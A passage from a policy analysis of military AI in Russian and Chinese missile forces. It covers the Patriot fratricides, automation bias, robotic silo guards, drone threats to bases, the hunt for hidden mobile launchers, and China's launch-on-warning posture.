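### The Patriot shootings

American and allied crews faced that problem during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April the system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and another Patriot unit shot it down, killing the pilot.

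The British board of inquiry found several causes of the first shooting. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked its normal communications with headquarters, which might have had more information. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

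The second shooting had an additional cause. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the crew checked a doubtful track. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it could fire once the launchers were ready. The commander thought a person would still have to decide to fire.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that Iraqi forces fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at areas defended by Patriot, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties there. Patriot radars therefore had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. As with false alarms of missile attack, even a very low error rate could produce a fatal mistake. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

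More people review a nuclear warning centre's reports than a Patriot battery's, and none of those people can fire a missile. But like the Patriot crews, they have little time, rarely see a real attack, and fear the consequences of waiting.

Agahi uses a more recent case to illustrate the danger of acting on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people.

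### Who trusts the machine

Accidents show that automation bias can kill people, but not how common it is or who is most prone to it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied these questions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft in images as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how they described the adviser.

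People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Whether people changed their minds also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in their own ability and how the adviser was described.

The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may be quite different among trained officers. The shape of the curve is still useful for planning their training, because a short course that explains what a warning program does could move an officer from mild distrust to excessive trust. Petrov understood how Oko failed, which takes much longer to learn.

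### Using the extra minutes

Stefanovich fears that automation bias could grow until it replaces human analysis. Officers would still assess the situation and make the decisions, but they would base their views solely on a machine's conclusions. In the false-alarm calculation, such an officer is a second sensor that makes the same errors as the first, so having a human in the loop would give the warning centre no additional protection.

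The opposite argument is that good software gives people more time to think. Messmer argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks better. If a program can recognise sunlight on clouds as a false alarm within ten seconds, nobody has to alert the president. In a real attack, cutting the assessment from five minutes to two would give the president three more minutes to decide. Ryabikhin lists technical mistakes and natural events among the causes of failure in warning systems, and better classification should help with both.

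The wait for radar confirmation would remain, however. If an AI system gives a 99 per cent probability of attack after two minutes, planners may be tempted to treat the radar's later report as unnecessary and use the time saved to launch earlier. They would then be more likely to act on a false alarm before anyone had discovered the error.

Whether better warning gives officers more time to check an alarm therefore depends on how a government uses the minutes gained. It could reserve them for checking by refusing to accept a program's output, whatever its stated confidence, in place of data from a second type of sensor. It could also give officers direct access to the satellite pictures and radar tracks, and have them record a judgment before they see the program's. In 1983 Petrov could ask specialists what they saw in the pictures. With a single fused display, he would have had only the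 computer's report of five missiles.

Officers would also need to practise disagreeing with the machine, in exercises that include convincing false alarms. Such an exercise could itself be mistaken for a real attack. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system and appeared on American screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes by asking the radar and satellite sites what their instruments showed.

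## Guarding missile bases and hiding mobile launchers

The Strategic Missile Forces have to protect their missiles from saboteurs and drones. They surround the silos with fences, cameras and guns. A mobile launcher needs guards too, but each escort vehicle, radar and radio that travels with it makes it easier to find.

### Armed robots

Between 2014 and 2016 Russian officials repeatedly announced armed robots for missile sites. In August 2014 Dmitry Andreyev, a defence ministry spokesman, said they would protect ICBM launch sites by 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014). The robot weighed 900 kilograms, carried a heavy machine gun and could drive at 45 kilometres an hour. Andreyev called it a "remote-controlled firing system" and expected testing to finish in 2014. But in January 2015 the ministry was still preparing for trials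 in the Astrakhan region, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Battle Robots Near Testing for Military Use* (2015).

The next year the ministry planned to test a mobile robot against mock saboteurs in its easternmost missile division. Its tasks would include tracking drones and identifying and destroying targets, according to Army Recognition's *Russia to start field-testing its new mobile robot* (2016). The Diplomat (2016) reported that the ministry had released almost no technical details, but that the robot was probably a version of the Platform-M, a remotely controlled vehicle with a rifle and four grenade launchers. Later that year Evgeny Shchelkanov, the missile forces' head of combat training, described a "small tractor" with machine guns that could detect targets in the dark. He said only that testing was complete, although The Moscow Times' headline, *Russian Rocket Troops Get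 Heavily Armed Robot* (2016), suggests a delivery.

The best-documented machine is a fixed sentry that passed military trials at Kozelsk, in the Kaluga region. It rises from a concrete cylinder within 30 seconds and fires bullets and grenades up to 400 metres. An operator controls it remotely, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016). Its designer, Dmitry Perminov, claimed its radar could detect a person about seven kilometres away. Cameras would then turn to the spot so the operator could identify the target before firing.

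In The War Zone's *Russia's Unmanned Missile Silo Sentry Is Right out of the Game "Contra"*, Tyler Rogoway identified several weaknesses in the sentry's design. The radar sits on the turret, so the sentry must stay open and exposed to keep watch. An operator can also control only one turret at a time, which could leave others idle if saboteurs attacked several silos at once.

Some of the terms are misleading. Army Recognition says the sentry fires in "automatic and semi-automatic mode", but for a gun these words normally describe how it fires while someone holds the trigger, not whether software chooses the target. In Russian usage, "robot" also covers remote-controlled devices, and *Russian robotics* cites a newspaper article that calls these the most common kind.

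None of these reports confirms that the robots entered service. In satellite images, Kristensen identified a new gun turret at one rebuilt Kozelsk silo and an unfinished turret at another about seven kilometres away. The images do not reveal the model of the guns or who fires them.

### The Typhoon-M and the Dym-2

The evidence is much better for the Typhoon-M, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle that protects Yars mobile missiles. Army Recognition's *Russian army to use unmanned ground robot Taifun-M* (2014) confusingly applied the name to an unmanned machine, but the vehicle in service has a crew of five, including a gunner, a radar operator and a drone operator. It carries a ground radar, a night sight and a small Eleron-3 drone, which usually searches up to five kilometres away. The gunner can fire its machine gun from under armour, using a remotely operated mount.

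The missile forces received a prototype of the Typhoon-M anti-sabotage vehicle in 2013 and 14 production vehicles in 2016, according to The War Zone's *Russia's "Counter-Sabotage Vehicle" Guards the Country's Mobile ICBMs*. The defence ministry counted 70 deliveries by January 2021, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces have received 70 BPDM Typhoon-M anti-sabotage armored vehicles*. Lenta.ru, a Russian news site citing the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, described the vehicle as still guarding mobile missiles in August 2026. None of these accounts mentions AI, and the crew seems to interpret the radar and drone images itself.

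The Dym-2 (*dym* means "smoke") protects silos. Turanskij, Avdeev and colleagues (2019) patented it in *FUME-2 Remote-Controlled Shooting Complex* as a gun that is stored in a closed container and rises to fire. It has television and thermal cameras, an infrared lamp, a loudspeaker and a microphone. One operator can control several guns from a distance, and a thief should not be able to fire a stolen one.

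In June 2026 the war correspondent Alexander Rogatkin published footage of the weapon. It has 80 barrels in eight blocks of ten and can hit a person in body armour at up to 150 metres, according to www1.ru's *80-barrel machine gun complex for RSF positions protection* (2026). It usually fires volleys of ten rounds and has enough ammunition for eight. One operator can control 16 modules from up to five kilometres away.

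Lenta.ru, relaying Rogatkin's account, adds that the Dym-2 can work automatically. That might mean it detects and follows targets by itself, or fires by itself. The patent's summary mentions only remote control, and the finished system records its operator's actions, which suggests that the designers expected a person to fire. The footage is good evidence that the weapon exists, but the evidence that it is deployed at silos is mainly Rogatkin's word, since neither report cites confirmation from the ministry.

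### Friend or foe

Software can already do much of the detection. A radar picks up movement, a thermal camera shows a warm body, and a trained program labels it a person. It is much harder to tell whether that person is a saboteur, a guard who has taken the wrong path or someone picking mushrooms. A saboteur can wear a Russian uniform and may differ from a guard only in orders and intentions, which a camera cannot record.

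Guards could carry radio tags that identify them to the gun. But a tag's battery can fail, so a missing signal is weak evidence that someone is hostile. The British Tornado that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003 had probably lost its identification signal. An enemy who kills a guard can also take the tag.

At a silo, a person's location is a better clue. If nobody has permission to be between two fences at night, a program can compare the camera picture with the gate records and alert the operator. An order over the loudspeaker then helps to identify the intruder, because a lost villager will probably stop and a saboteur may run. A person running at five metres a second takes 30 seconds to cover the Dym-2's range, so the operator has a little time to watch what happens.

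During tests of the Kozelsk sentry, its camera filmed a real thief sawing through an electric cable. Guards went out and caught him, whereas a gun that fired at every unauthorised person would have killed him.

Mobile launchers are harder to guard because their crews operate on forest roads that loggers and villagers may also use. Without a permanent fence, guards cannot easily tell an intruder from a passer-by, and stopping everyone would reveal that there was something to guard.

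Drones leave an operator even less time to react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses 150 metres in about five seconds. In that time, an operator watching 16 guns would have to notice it, select the right gun and decide whether the drone was Russian. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest against drones. The risk is also easier to accept, because the most likely mistake is shooting down one of the force's own aircraft, although bullets that missed could still do damage where they landed. Designers could let a gun fire automatically at small flying objects but require an operator to approve fire at people.

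AI can also improve a gun's aim without choosing its target. In October 2026 a Russian National Guard soldier showed Vesti the Kalitka, a turret whose software corrects aiming errors so that ten shots should be enough to hit a target. The soldier said the operator remained in full control. Vesti did not connect the turret with the missile forces, but it could help a Dym-2 operator, who has only eight volleys.

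### Drones over the bases

In 2025, the missile forces more than doubled their drone fleet and formed an Unmanned Systems Service, which greatly increased the number of trained specialists, according to TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025). Karakaev gave no totals, so the fleet could have grown from dozens of aircraft or from thousands.

Zvezda reported on an August 2026 exercise in which mock saboteurs landed near a convoy's route. An Eleron-7 drone searched the area while smaller drones checked nearby woods, and the operators worked out how many saboteurs there were and what weapons they carried. Soldiers then drove to the spot in armoured cars and fought them on foot. The convoy arrived on time, and its crews camouflaged the vehicles.

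The Eleron-7 takes nearly ten minutes to prepare, and a platoon had to secure the launch point first. In a real patrol, those soldiers and the drone's radio signals could help an opponent find the convoy. If software on the drone recognised people in its video, the drone could send a short alert instead of continuous pictures, which would reduce the radio traffic.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed how drones could threaten a nuclear force. Its security service, the SBU, smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks, parked the trucks near bomber bases and opened the container roofs remotely. The drones struck four bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks. The SBU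 said when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route.

Distance no longer protects these bases from small drones, which can be launched from a truck parked several kilometres away. Guards at the fence could do little about such a truck, so defenders now have to watch the surrounding roads and lorry parks. They also cannot rely on jamming, because a drone that recognises its target can fly the last part of its route without a pilot.

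Missiles are harder targets than bombers parked in the open. A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive could not break through a silo's lid, though it might damage an antenna or a guard post. A mobile launcher outside its shelter is much more vulnerable, because a small explosion could wreck its tyres, its lifting gear or the missile itself.

The attack also raised the problem of entanglement, because the bombers Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine's cities are also part of its nuclear force. Russia's published deterrence policy allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Russia did not respond that way, and although it lost some bombers, its missiles were unaffected. A large number of drones appearing at missile bases during a crisis with the United States would be more alarming, especially if nobody knew who had sent them.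 The European Leadership Network found that Russian writers were already worried by 2023 that AI-enabled drones could target nuclear forces or their command sites.

Ukraine's drones have continued to reach distant military areas, and in August 2026 they entered the Arkhangelsk region, where Russia launches satellites and ICBMs (Safronov, 2026, *Ukrainian Drones Reach Arkhangelsk Region, Where Russia Launches Rassvet Satellites and ICBMs*). The launch site there is a test centre, not a missile division's base.

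### Mozyr

The Soviet Union also tried to protect silos from nuclear warheads in the last moments of their flight. The system, called Mozyr, would have fired a dense cloud of metal projectiles into a warhead's path. Work began in the mid-1970s and involved 250 enterprises, according to The War Zone's *Soviets Tested ICBM Silo Defense System*. Accounts differ on how many barrels the launcher had, from 80 to several hundred.

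Mozyr's own sensors detected the warhead. Its fire-control system calculated where to aim and how dense the cloud of projectiles had to be, with little input from an operator. The warhead and the projectiles met at about six kilometres a second. At that speed, each kilogram of metal strikes with about 18 million joules, more than four times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, so the projectiles needed no explosive.

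No person could have aimed it, because a warhead covers the last three kilometres in half a second. Telling friend from foe is also much easier here than at the fence, since almost nothing friendly falls towards a silo that fast. A false alarm would scatter metal over the base and waste the ammunition, but that is far less serious than launching a missile by mistake. Fixed automation suits this job, and the known accounts do not describe machine learning.

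Soviet engineers tested prototypes of Mozyr on the Kamchatka peninsula between 1985 and 1988, firing unarmed ICBMs at a simulated silo. According to available accounts, the system could intercept a warhead, though many details remain unconfirmed. Funding ended in 1991, and Mozyr never entered service. Unconfirmed reports of a revival appeared in 2012, but nothing seems to have followed. A modern version would have to deal with several warheads arriving together and with gliders that change course, and it would not protect mobile launchers hidden in forests.

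### The case that launchers can no longer hide

Remote detection by an opponent is a more serious threat to mobile launchers than sabotage. This matters beyond Russia because China also relies on mobile missiles.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known argument that missiles are becoming harder to hide. They argue that accurate weapons have made silos less protective and that better sensors are now making concealment less effective. Satellites, aircraft and drones now collect more kinds of signal, watch for longer, produce sharper pictures and send them back faster. A radar satellite can detect a truck at night or through cloud, and its operators can use an intercepted radio message to decide where to point it.

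They tested the argument on North Korea, a small country with a limited road network, and concluded that radar satellites and drones could monitor much of that network. Russia is far larger, and its air defences would keep most drones away. AI would help most with the volume of data, because a program can check images of every road in a missile division's patrol area, whereas human analysts look only at the most likely ones.

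Past hunts for mobile launchers have had mixed results. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft searched for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles for weeks, but the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) could not confirm the destruction of a single mobile launcher. Strike crews sighted launchers on 42 occasions but located them well enough to release weapons only eight times. Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025, when its military claimed to have put about half of Iran's launchers out of action in twelve days. By its own count, many launchers still survived, even though Israel controlled the air over much of western Iran, an advantage no country could expect over Russia at the start of a nuclear war.

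### The growing circle

A picture of a launcher starts to go out of date as soon as a satellite takes it. If the launcher drives at speed *v* for time *t*, it can be anywhere within a circle whose area is

area = π × (*v* × *t*)².

The area to search grows with the square of the time, so a delay four times as long makes it sixteen times as large. The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour and a program that mistakes one object for a launcher in every 100 square kilometres. The last column gives the minimum number of warheads needed to cover the circle if each could destroy a launcher within three kilometres, an invented figure. An attacker would need more because the areas destroyed by real explosions would have to overlap.

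| Time since last sighting | Radius | Area | False candidates | Warheads to cover the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | About 3 | At least 12 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | About 13 | At least 45 |
| 45 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | About 28 | At least 100 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,027 km² | About 50 | At least 178 |

After 15 minutes, an attacker could aim at the real launcher and all three false ones. After an hour, this would take about 51 warheads for one truck. The launcher can also move during the missile's flight. If analysts spend 15 minutes on a picture and the missile then flies for 30, the launcher has had 45 minutes to move, unless something keeps watching it and can redirect the warhead.

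Launchers' reliance on roads shrinks these search areas. Suppose the region has 100 metres of suitable road for every square kilometre and launchers stay within a kilometre of a road. The strips beside the roads then cover about a fifth of the circle, and the false candidates after an hour fall from 50 to 10. Winding roads also prevent a launcher from driving in a straight line for an hour. Its crew can lengthen the search by travelling further. Yars crews practise marches of up to 100 kilometres and camouflage their vehicles at field positions, according to www1.ru's *Formidable "Yars" of the Yoshkar-Ola Missile Division on Combat Duty* (2025). TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces upgrade combat control systems* reported that the command system the forces began adopting in 2014 was also supposed to allow longer patrol routes.

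If a sensor tracks the launcher continuously, there is no gap and no circle to search. But the tracking has to continue through forests, tunnels, garages and jamming, because the circle starts to grow again once the opponent loses the launcher. An opponent with a 95 per cent chance of keeping track of a launcher through each hour has only a 29 per cent chance of doing so for a whole day.

### Decoys and the last few launchers

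AI could also cut the number of false candidates. If a better program made one false identification per 1,000 square kilometres, an hour's delay would produce five false candidates instead of 50. That rate also depends on what the launcher's owner does.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that hides as much as the side that searches, because it can improve deception as well as detection. A program that looks for launchers relies on patterns, and an opponent who can guess those patterns can fake them. An inflatable truck may fool a camera but not a radar. A convincing decoy would also need metal reflectors, a warm engine and the right radio traffic, and software could coordinate these across many decoy convoys.

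If Russia gave each of its 198 truck-mounted missiles three good decoys, an opponent would face 792 possible targets. Even a program that rejected 90 per cent of the decoys and recognised 99 per cent of the real launchers would leave about 59 decoys on the target list and miss two real launchers. The attacker would use some extra warheads on the decoys, but the two missed launchers could fire back, and a Yars missile can carry up to four nuclear warheads.

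An attacker has to find nearly every launcher. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the 198 launchers, about ten would survive on average. The chance of destroying them all would be about one in 26,000 if the outcomes were independent. At 99 per cent, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would still be only 14 per cent. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one intercepted code might expose many launchers and one new kind of camouflage might hide many. That makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than these figures suggest.

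Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly conclude in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any government enough confidence for a disarming first strike, since the target can respond with decoys and other countermeasures. An attacker also cannot rehearse against the real force in wartime conditions, so it would have to trust a detection rate measured on peacetime patrols. Even if it found every mobile launcher, missile submarines could retaliate.

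Decoys and long patrol routes protect only mobile launchers that have left their bases in time. In peacetime, crews keep many launchers at known bases, where an attacker needs no AI to find them. A surprise attack might therefore destroy much of the mobile force, but an attacker who struck after several days of crisis would face a far harder search.

On balance, the sceptics are more convincing on whether a complete disarming strike against Russia could work. But Lieber and Press are right that hiding mobile launchers now takes more effort, and a small force with few roads and weak air defences is at greater risk than Russia's.

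### The fear of being found

A search system can make a crisis more dangerous even if it works poorly. Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 RAND paper that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what opponents believe it can do as on what it can actually do. The owner of the launchers cannot inspect the other side's software, and the other side has no good way to reassure the owner, because revealing what the software misses would show the owner how to hide the launchers.

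A cautious planner may then assume that mobile launchers can be found. If Russia's leaders believed that their launchers could be found within an hour, they might send them out of garrison at the first sign of trouble. American satellites would detect dozens of launchers leaving their bases, and preparations for an attack would look the same. The leaders might also give local commanders more authority to fire, or rely more heavily on launch on warning. Both would make a mistaken launch more likely, even if the search software could not distinguish missile launchers from other trucks.

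The possibility of a partly successful strike adds to Russia's fear, because an opponent might rely on its missile defences to stop the surviving missiles. The opponent's leaders might never take that gamble, but Russia's leaders could not be sure that they wouldn't.

The owner can respond more safely by adding shelters, decoys and field positions, which make launchers harder to find without requiring anyone to fire sooner. Convincing decoys also complicate arms control, because they make it harder to count missiles through inspections or satellite images. A government could limit this problem by letting inspectors count the real launchers at their bases in peacetime and keeping the decoys for a crisis.

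## China's Rocket Force

China's Rocket Force operates nuclear missiles and most of the conventional ballistic missiles that China would fire in a war over Taiwan, whereas Russia's missile branch operates only nuclear missiles for now. Software that helps aim a Chinese conventional missile may therefore run close to the systems that carry nuclear orders. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, the Chinese government has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. It keeps the launch decision with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces.

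### Orders from the Party

An order to fire would pass from the Commission to the Rocket Force, then to a regional missile base, a brigade and finally a launch crew. A separate organisation, Base 67, looks after the warheads and keeps most of them away from the missiles. A crew without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war, even if an officer or a computer orders it to fire. Theatre commands, the headquarters that would run a regional war, can direct conventional missile units but cannot order nuclear use.

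Xi Jinping reorganised the bodies around this chain in April 2024, when he dissolved the Strategic Support Force and put its successors directly under the Commission. One of them, the Aerospace Force, now runs large early-warning radars that used to belong to the Air Force, according to The Diplomat's *How China Integrated the PLA’s Aerospace-Related Forces* (2025). The Air Force kept the air-defence missiles. Another successor, the Information Support Force, maintains the military's networks.

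A radar warning would start with the Aerospace Force, probably travel over the Information Support Force's networks, and might lead to orders to both the Rocket Force and the Air Force. Only the Central Military Commission has authority over all four. This protects the Party's control, but it leaves a few people with little time to assess reports from several organisations. Planners want AI to combine data in situations like this.

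The Commission had seven members in October 2022. By the end of January 2026, the Party had removed or begun investigating five of them, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who oversees military discipline. Two people can assemble faster than seven during an attack, but they are less likely to include someone who questions a false alarm.

### From absorbing an attack to answering a warning

China long planned to ride out a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived, much as the Soviet Union did. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by researchers at the Academy of Military Science, says that China could instead fire after confirming that nuclear missiles were on their way but before they exploded, and that this would be consistent with its no-first-use pledge.

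The Pentagon uses the term "early warning counterstrike" for launch on warning by China. The most recent public assessment is the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then corroborate the alert.

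An alert four minutes after launch would leave China about 26 minutes before an American ICBM arrived, or 11 minutes before the arrival of a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight time. In that time, officers would have to wait for the radars, reach the Commission and launch their own missiles from the silos.

The Rocket Force has included launch-on-warning responses in its exercises since 2017, and in December 2024 it launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre. The Department of War takes the December launches as a sign that crews can fire many silo missiles quickly. The launches are weaker evidence about the steps before launch, because crews in a planned test do not have to decide whether a warning is true. Chinese military writings suggest that several command bodies staffed by people would take part in a real response, so China does not appear to be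 planning for automatic retaliation.

The Department also thinks the Rocket Force has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos in its three new fields. But those missiles may not have warheads. Kristensen and colleagues believe China still stores nearly all its warheads separately. If so, crews would have to arm most of the missiles during a crisis before China could launch them on warning. American satellites might detect that work, and American officers might then wonder whether China was preparing to strike first.

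The Pentagon's best-known forecast of China's nuclear growth was too low, despite the department's institutional interest in taking Chinese forces seriously. In 2020 it expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s of warheads, to double over ten years. The stockpile was in the low 600s by 2024, and the Pentagon now expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that this growth is consistent with the old strategy. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders have sized the force since the 1960s according to whom they saw as the main adversary, and that adversary has changed. If Zhang is right, the faster procedures may still be meant to ensure that China can retaliate.

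China's no-first-use pledge still depends on sensors. If Chinese leaders launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm, they would break the pledge while believing they had kept it. They could make the same mistake if the alarm were real but the incoming missile carried a conventional warhead.

### What "intelligentized" means

Chinese theorists divide the history of war into ages defined by technology, from swords and spears through firearms and machines to information networks. They expect AI to define the next age, which they call intelligentized warfare. The government's 2019 defence white paper described it as "on the horizon", and the National Defence University featured it prominently in its 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*.

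The 2020 edition is a textbook, so Mayer (2025) goes too far in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* by calling it a decisive turn in doctrine. Puranen and Kukkola point out that China's current strategic guidelines still describe the present form of war as "informatised", meaning that it relies on sensors, networks and precision weapons. Official sources place intelligentized warfare in its earliest phase and give no date for its arrival.

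Much of the theory is about how people and machines would make decisions together. In *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida reviews articles from the army newspaper *PLA Daily* and similar publications. In one, Xu Chunlei and two co-authors predict a "command brain", a computer that would take part in the reasoning. Computers now collect and pass on information for a commander, who decides.

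Li Minghai, of the National Defence University, would leave decisions that need creativity to people and give machines the work that needs speed and precision. A "cloud brain" would connect scattered units and reorganise the network after a cyberattack. Li also thinks AI might one day make strategic decisions without human involvement.

Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science are more cautious, and divide command into three levels. At the tactical level, which includes air and missile defence, they want AI to have command authority because people react too slowly, though humans should take over in politically sensitive cases. Commanders planning a campaign could hand part of the work to AI, including choosing targets. At the strategic level, people should decide when to start and stop fighting, and should control any weapon that can cause mass casualties.

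These levels are hard to separate in the Rocket Force. Its DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Under Yuan's scheme, software might choose the target for a conventional DF-26 strike on an air base, while only people could order a nuclear strike from the same kind of launcher. Missile defence also counts as tactical, even when the incoming missile is nuclear. A program authorised to classify that missile and shoot at it could therefore produce the report that the Commission uses to decide whether to retaliate.

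The other main theme is linking sensors to weapons. Chinese writers call the network of sensors, command posts and weapons an "operation system", and the aim is to paralyse the opponent's system by hitting its most important points. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, the Chinese military's core concept for a war with the United States, applies this idea. Under a central command, AI would sort large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces, and commanders would strike those points from land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.

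China had more than 500 satellites capable of reconnaissance by the end of 2024, including 67 launched that year. The Department of War reports that China is also investing in satellites that detect and track targets automatically from low orbit. The Rocket Force has much to gain from these satellites because its conventional missiles can reach ships thousands of kilometres away, but its own units cannot detect ships at that distance.

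### Research on the missiles themselves

Little of this theory concerns nuclear missiles. The writers Iida quotes on command include staff of the National Defence University, the Academy of Military Science and the army's academy of armoured forces, and they mostly discuss the battlefield. The Department of War describes China's nuclear progress without attributing any of it to AI.

Engineers within the missile force have published on narrower problems. In 2013 Xiao-Sheng Si and colleagues, several of them at the Xi'an Institute of High-Tech, an engineering school of the missile force, described a method for predicting how long a part will last. They tested it on gyroscopes from an inertial navigation system, which measures its own movement and so can guide a vehicle without outside signals. A gyroscope's readings drift as it ages. The model treats the drift as a steady trend plus random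 variation and estimates when it will first cross the limit at which the part counts as failed. On average,

remaining life = (limit − present drift) ÷ drift added per month.

If a gyroscope's drift is 7 units and rises by an average of 0.2 units a month, it will take 15 months on average to reach a limit of 10. If the monthly change has a standard deviation of 0.3 units, the forecast has a standard deviation of nearly six months, so a cautious technician would replace the part well before the fifteenth month. Each new reading updates the trend.

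This method is more applicable to missiles than the Russian experiment on air conditioners, because technicians can measure a gyroscope's drift on the ground without firing anything. Its publication does not establish that any missile brigade uses it.

Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, reported in *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) that Chinese researchers were also applying neural networks to the control of hypersonic gliders. As with Russia's Avangard, such software would steer a weapon after people had decided to fire it.

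The public evidence on concealment is better for jammers than for AI. According to the Department of War, China is probably developing jammers against radar satellites. Jamming could protect mobile launchers even from very good search software, since the software cannot recognise a launcher that the satellite failed to image. But it could also draw attention to the jammed area.

### How the Chinese and Russian debates differ

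Puranen and Kukkola compared what Chinese and Russian authors wrote about military AI between January 2014 and October 2024. The Russian texts came mainly from military journals, with some from foreign-policy journals, official documents and news articles. The Chinese texts included books, academic articles, websites that republish scholarship, and military newspapers. Puranen and Kukkola marked each reference to AI technology, sorted the references into themes and condensed these into "core assumptions", seven for Russia and six for China.

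Russian and Chinese authors expect AI to speed up command, connect sensors with weapons and make unmanned systems cheap and common. They also compare their countries with the United States and fear falling behind it. Russian authors mostly want AI to support commanders and fit it into older ideas about information and deterrence. Chinese authors expect a larger change, in which people and machines form a "hybrid intelligence" and large units break up into shifting groups of soldiers and drones.

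Two Chinese authors, Hu and Sun, offer a timetable in which AI would handle routine tasks such as intelligence analysis until about 2030. Around the 2050s, drones and small swarms would fight increasingly without human control. In a distant later phase, machines with general intelligence would command whole formations and design their operations. The 2020 textbook focuses more on the near future and presents AI as a chance for China to "leap" from a trailing position to a leading one.

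The most interesting difference for missile forces is that none of the six Chinese assumptions is about nuclear weapons, while one of the seven Russian assumptions is that AI will change strategic stability through its effects on nuclear command, early warning and missile defence. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China, as a rising power, sees AI more as an opportunity, while Russia sees more of a threat. Secrecy could also explain the difference, if Chinese officers who work on nuclear command are not allowed to publish about it.

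The study's method cannot distinguish between these explanations. Puranen and Kukkola do not count how many authors hold each view, and they drew on different kinds of publication in the two countries. Chinese leaders also officially define the current "form of warfare", so Chinese authors may agree partly because they are expected to. The study is good evidence that Chinese theorists have larger ambitions for AI than Russian ones, but it is a poor guide to what the Rocket Force is building. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that the two countries do not share a single view of future war.

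### Political control and mistrust

The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute leadership of the armed forces, which gives it a strong reason to keep its most important military decision, whether to launch nuclear missiles, away from machines. Mayer reads the 2020 textbook as presenting AI as a way to speed up central decisions rather than delegate them. China has also affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, including in a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden.

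Leaders who distrust their officers may find automation attractive. Since 2023 Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, several of their deputies and a leading engineer. Xi replaced senior officers with outsiders from the navy and air force. In October 2025 the Party expelled one of these outsiders, Wang Houbin, who had commanded the force since 2023.

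The reports that reach the top have also been unreliable. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the Commission, criticised poor equipment and false reports sent to its leaders. The Party later expelled him too. The Department of War links corrupt procurement to malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A leader who receives unreliable reports has good reason to want sensors that report a lid's condition directly rather than through an officer.

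Fear of a disarming strike tends to have the same effect. Saalman argues that American writers worry mainly about false alarms, whereas Chinese writers worry more about missing a real attack. A government with that fear might set its warning software to report fainter signals, despite the extra false alarms.

Still, distrust of officers is a poor argument for automatic launch. A leader may fear that officers will fire without permission or that they will fail to fire when ordered. China already guards against unauthorised launch by storing warheads apart from missiles. An automatic system would help against refusal to fire, but Xi would have to buy it from the defence industry that supplied the faulty silo lids. It would also need armed missiles on alert, and anyone who corrupted the software might be able to fire them.

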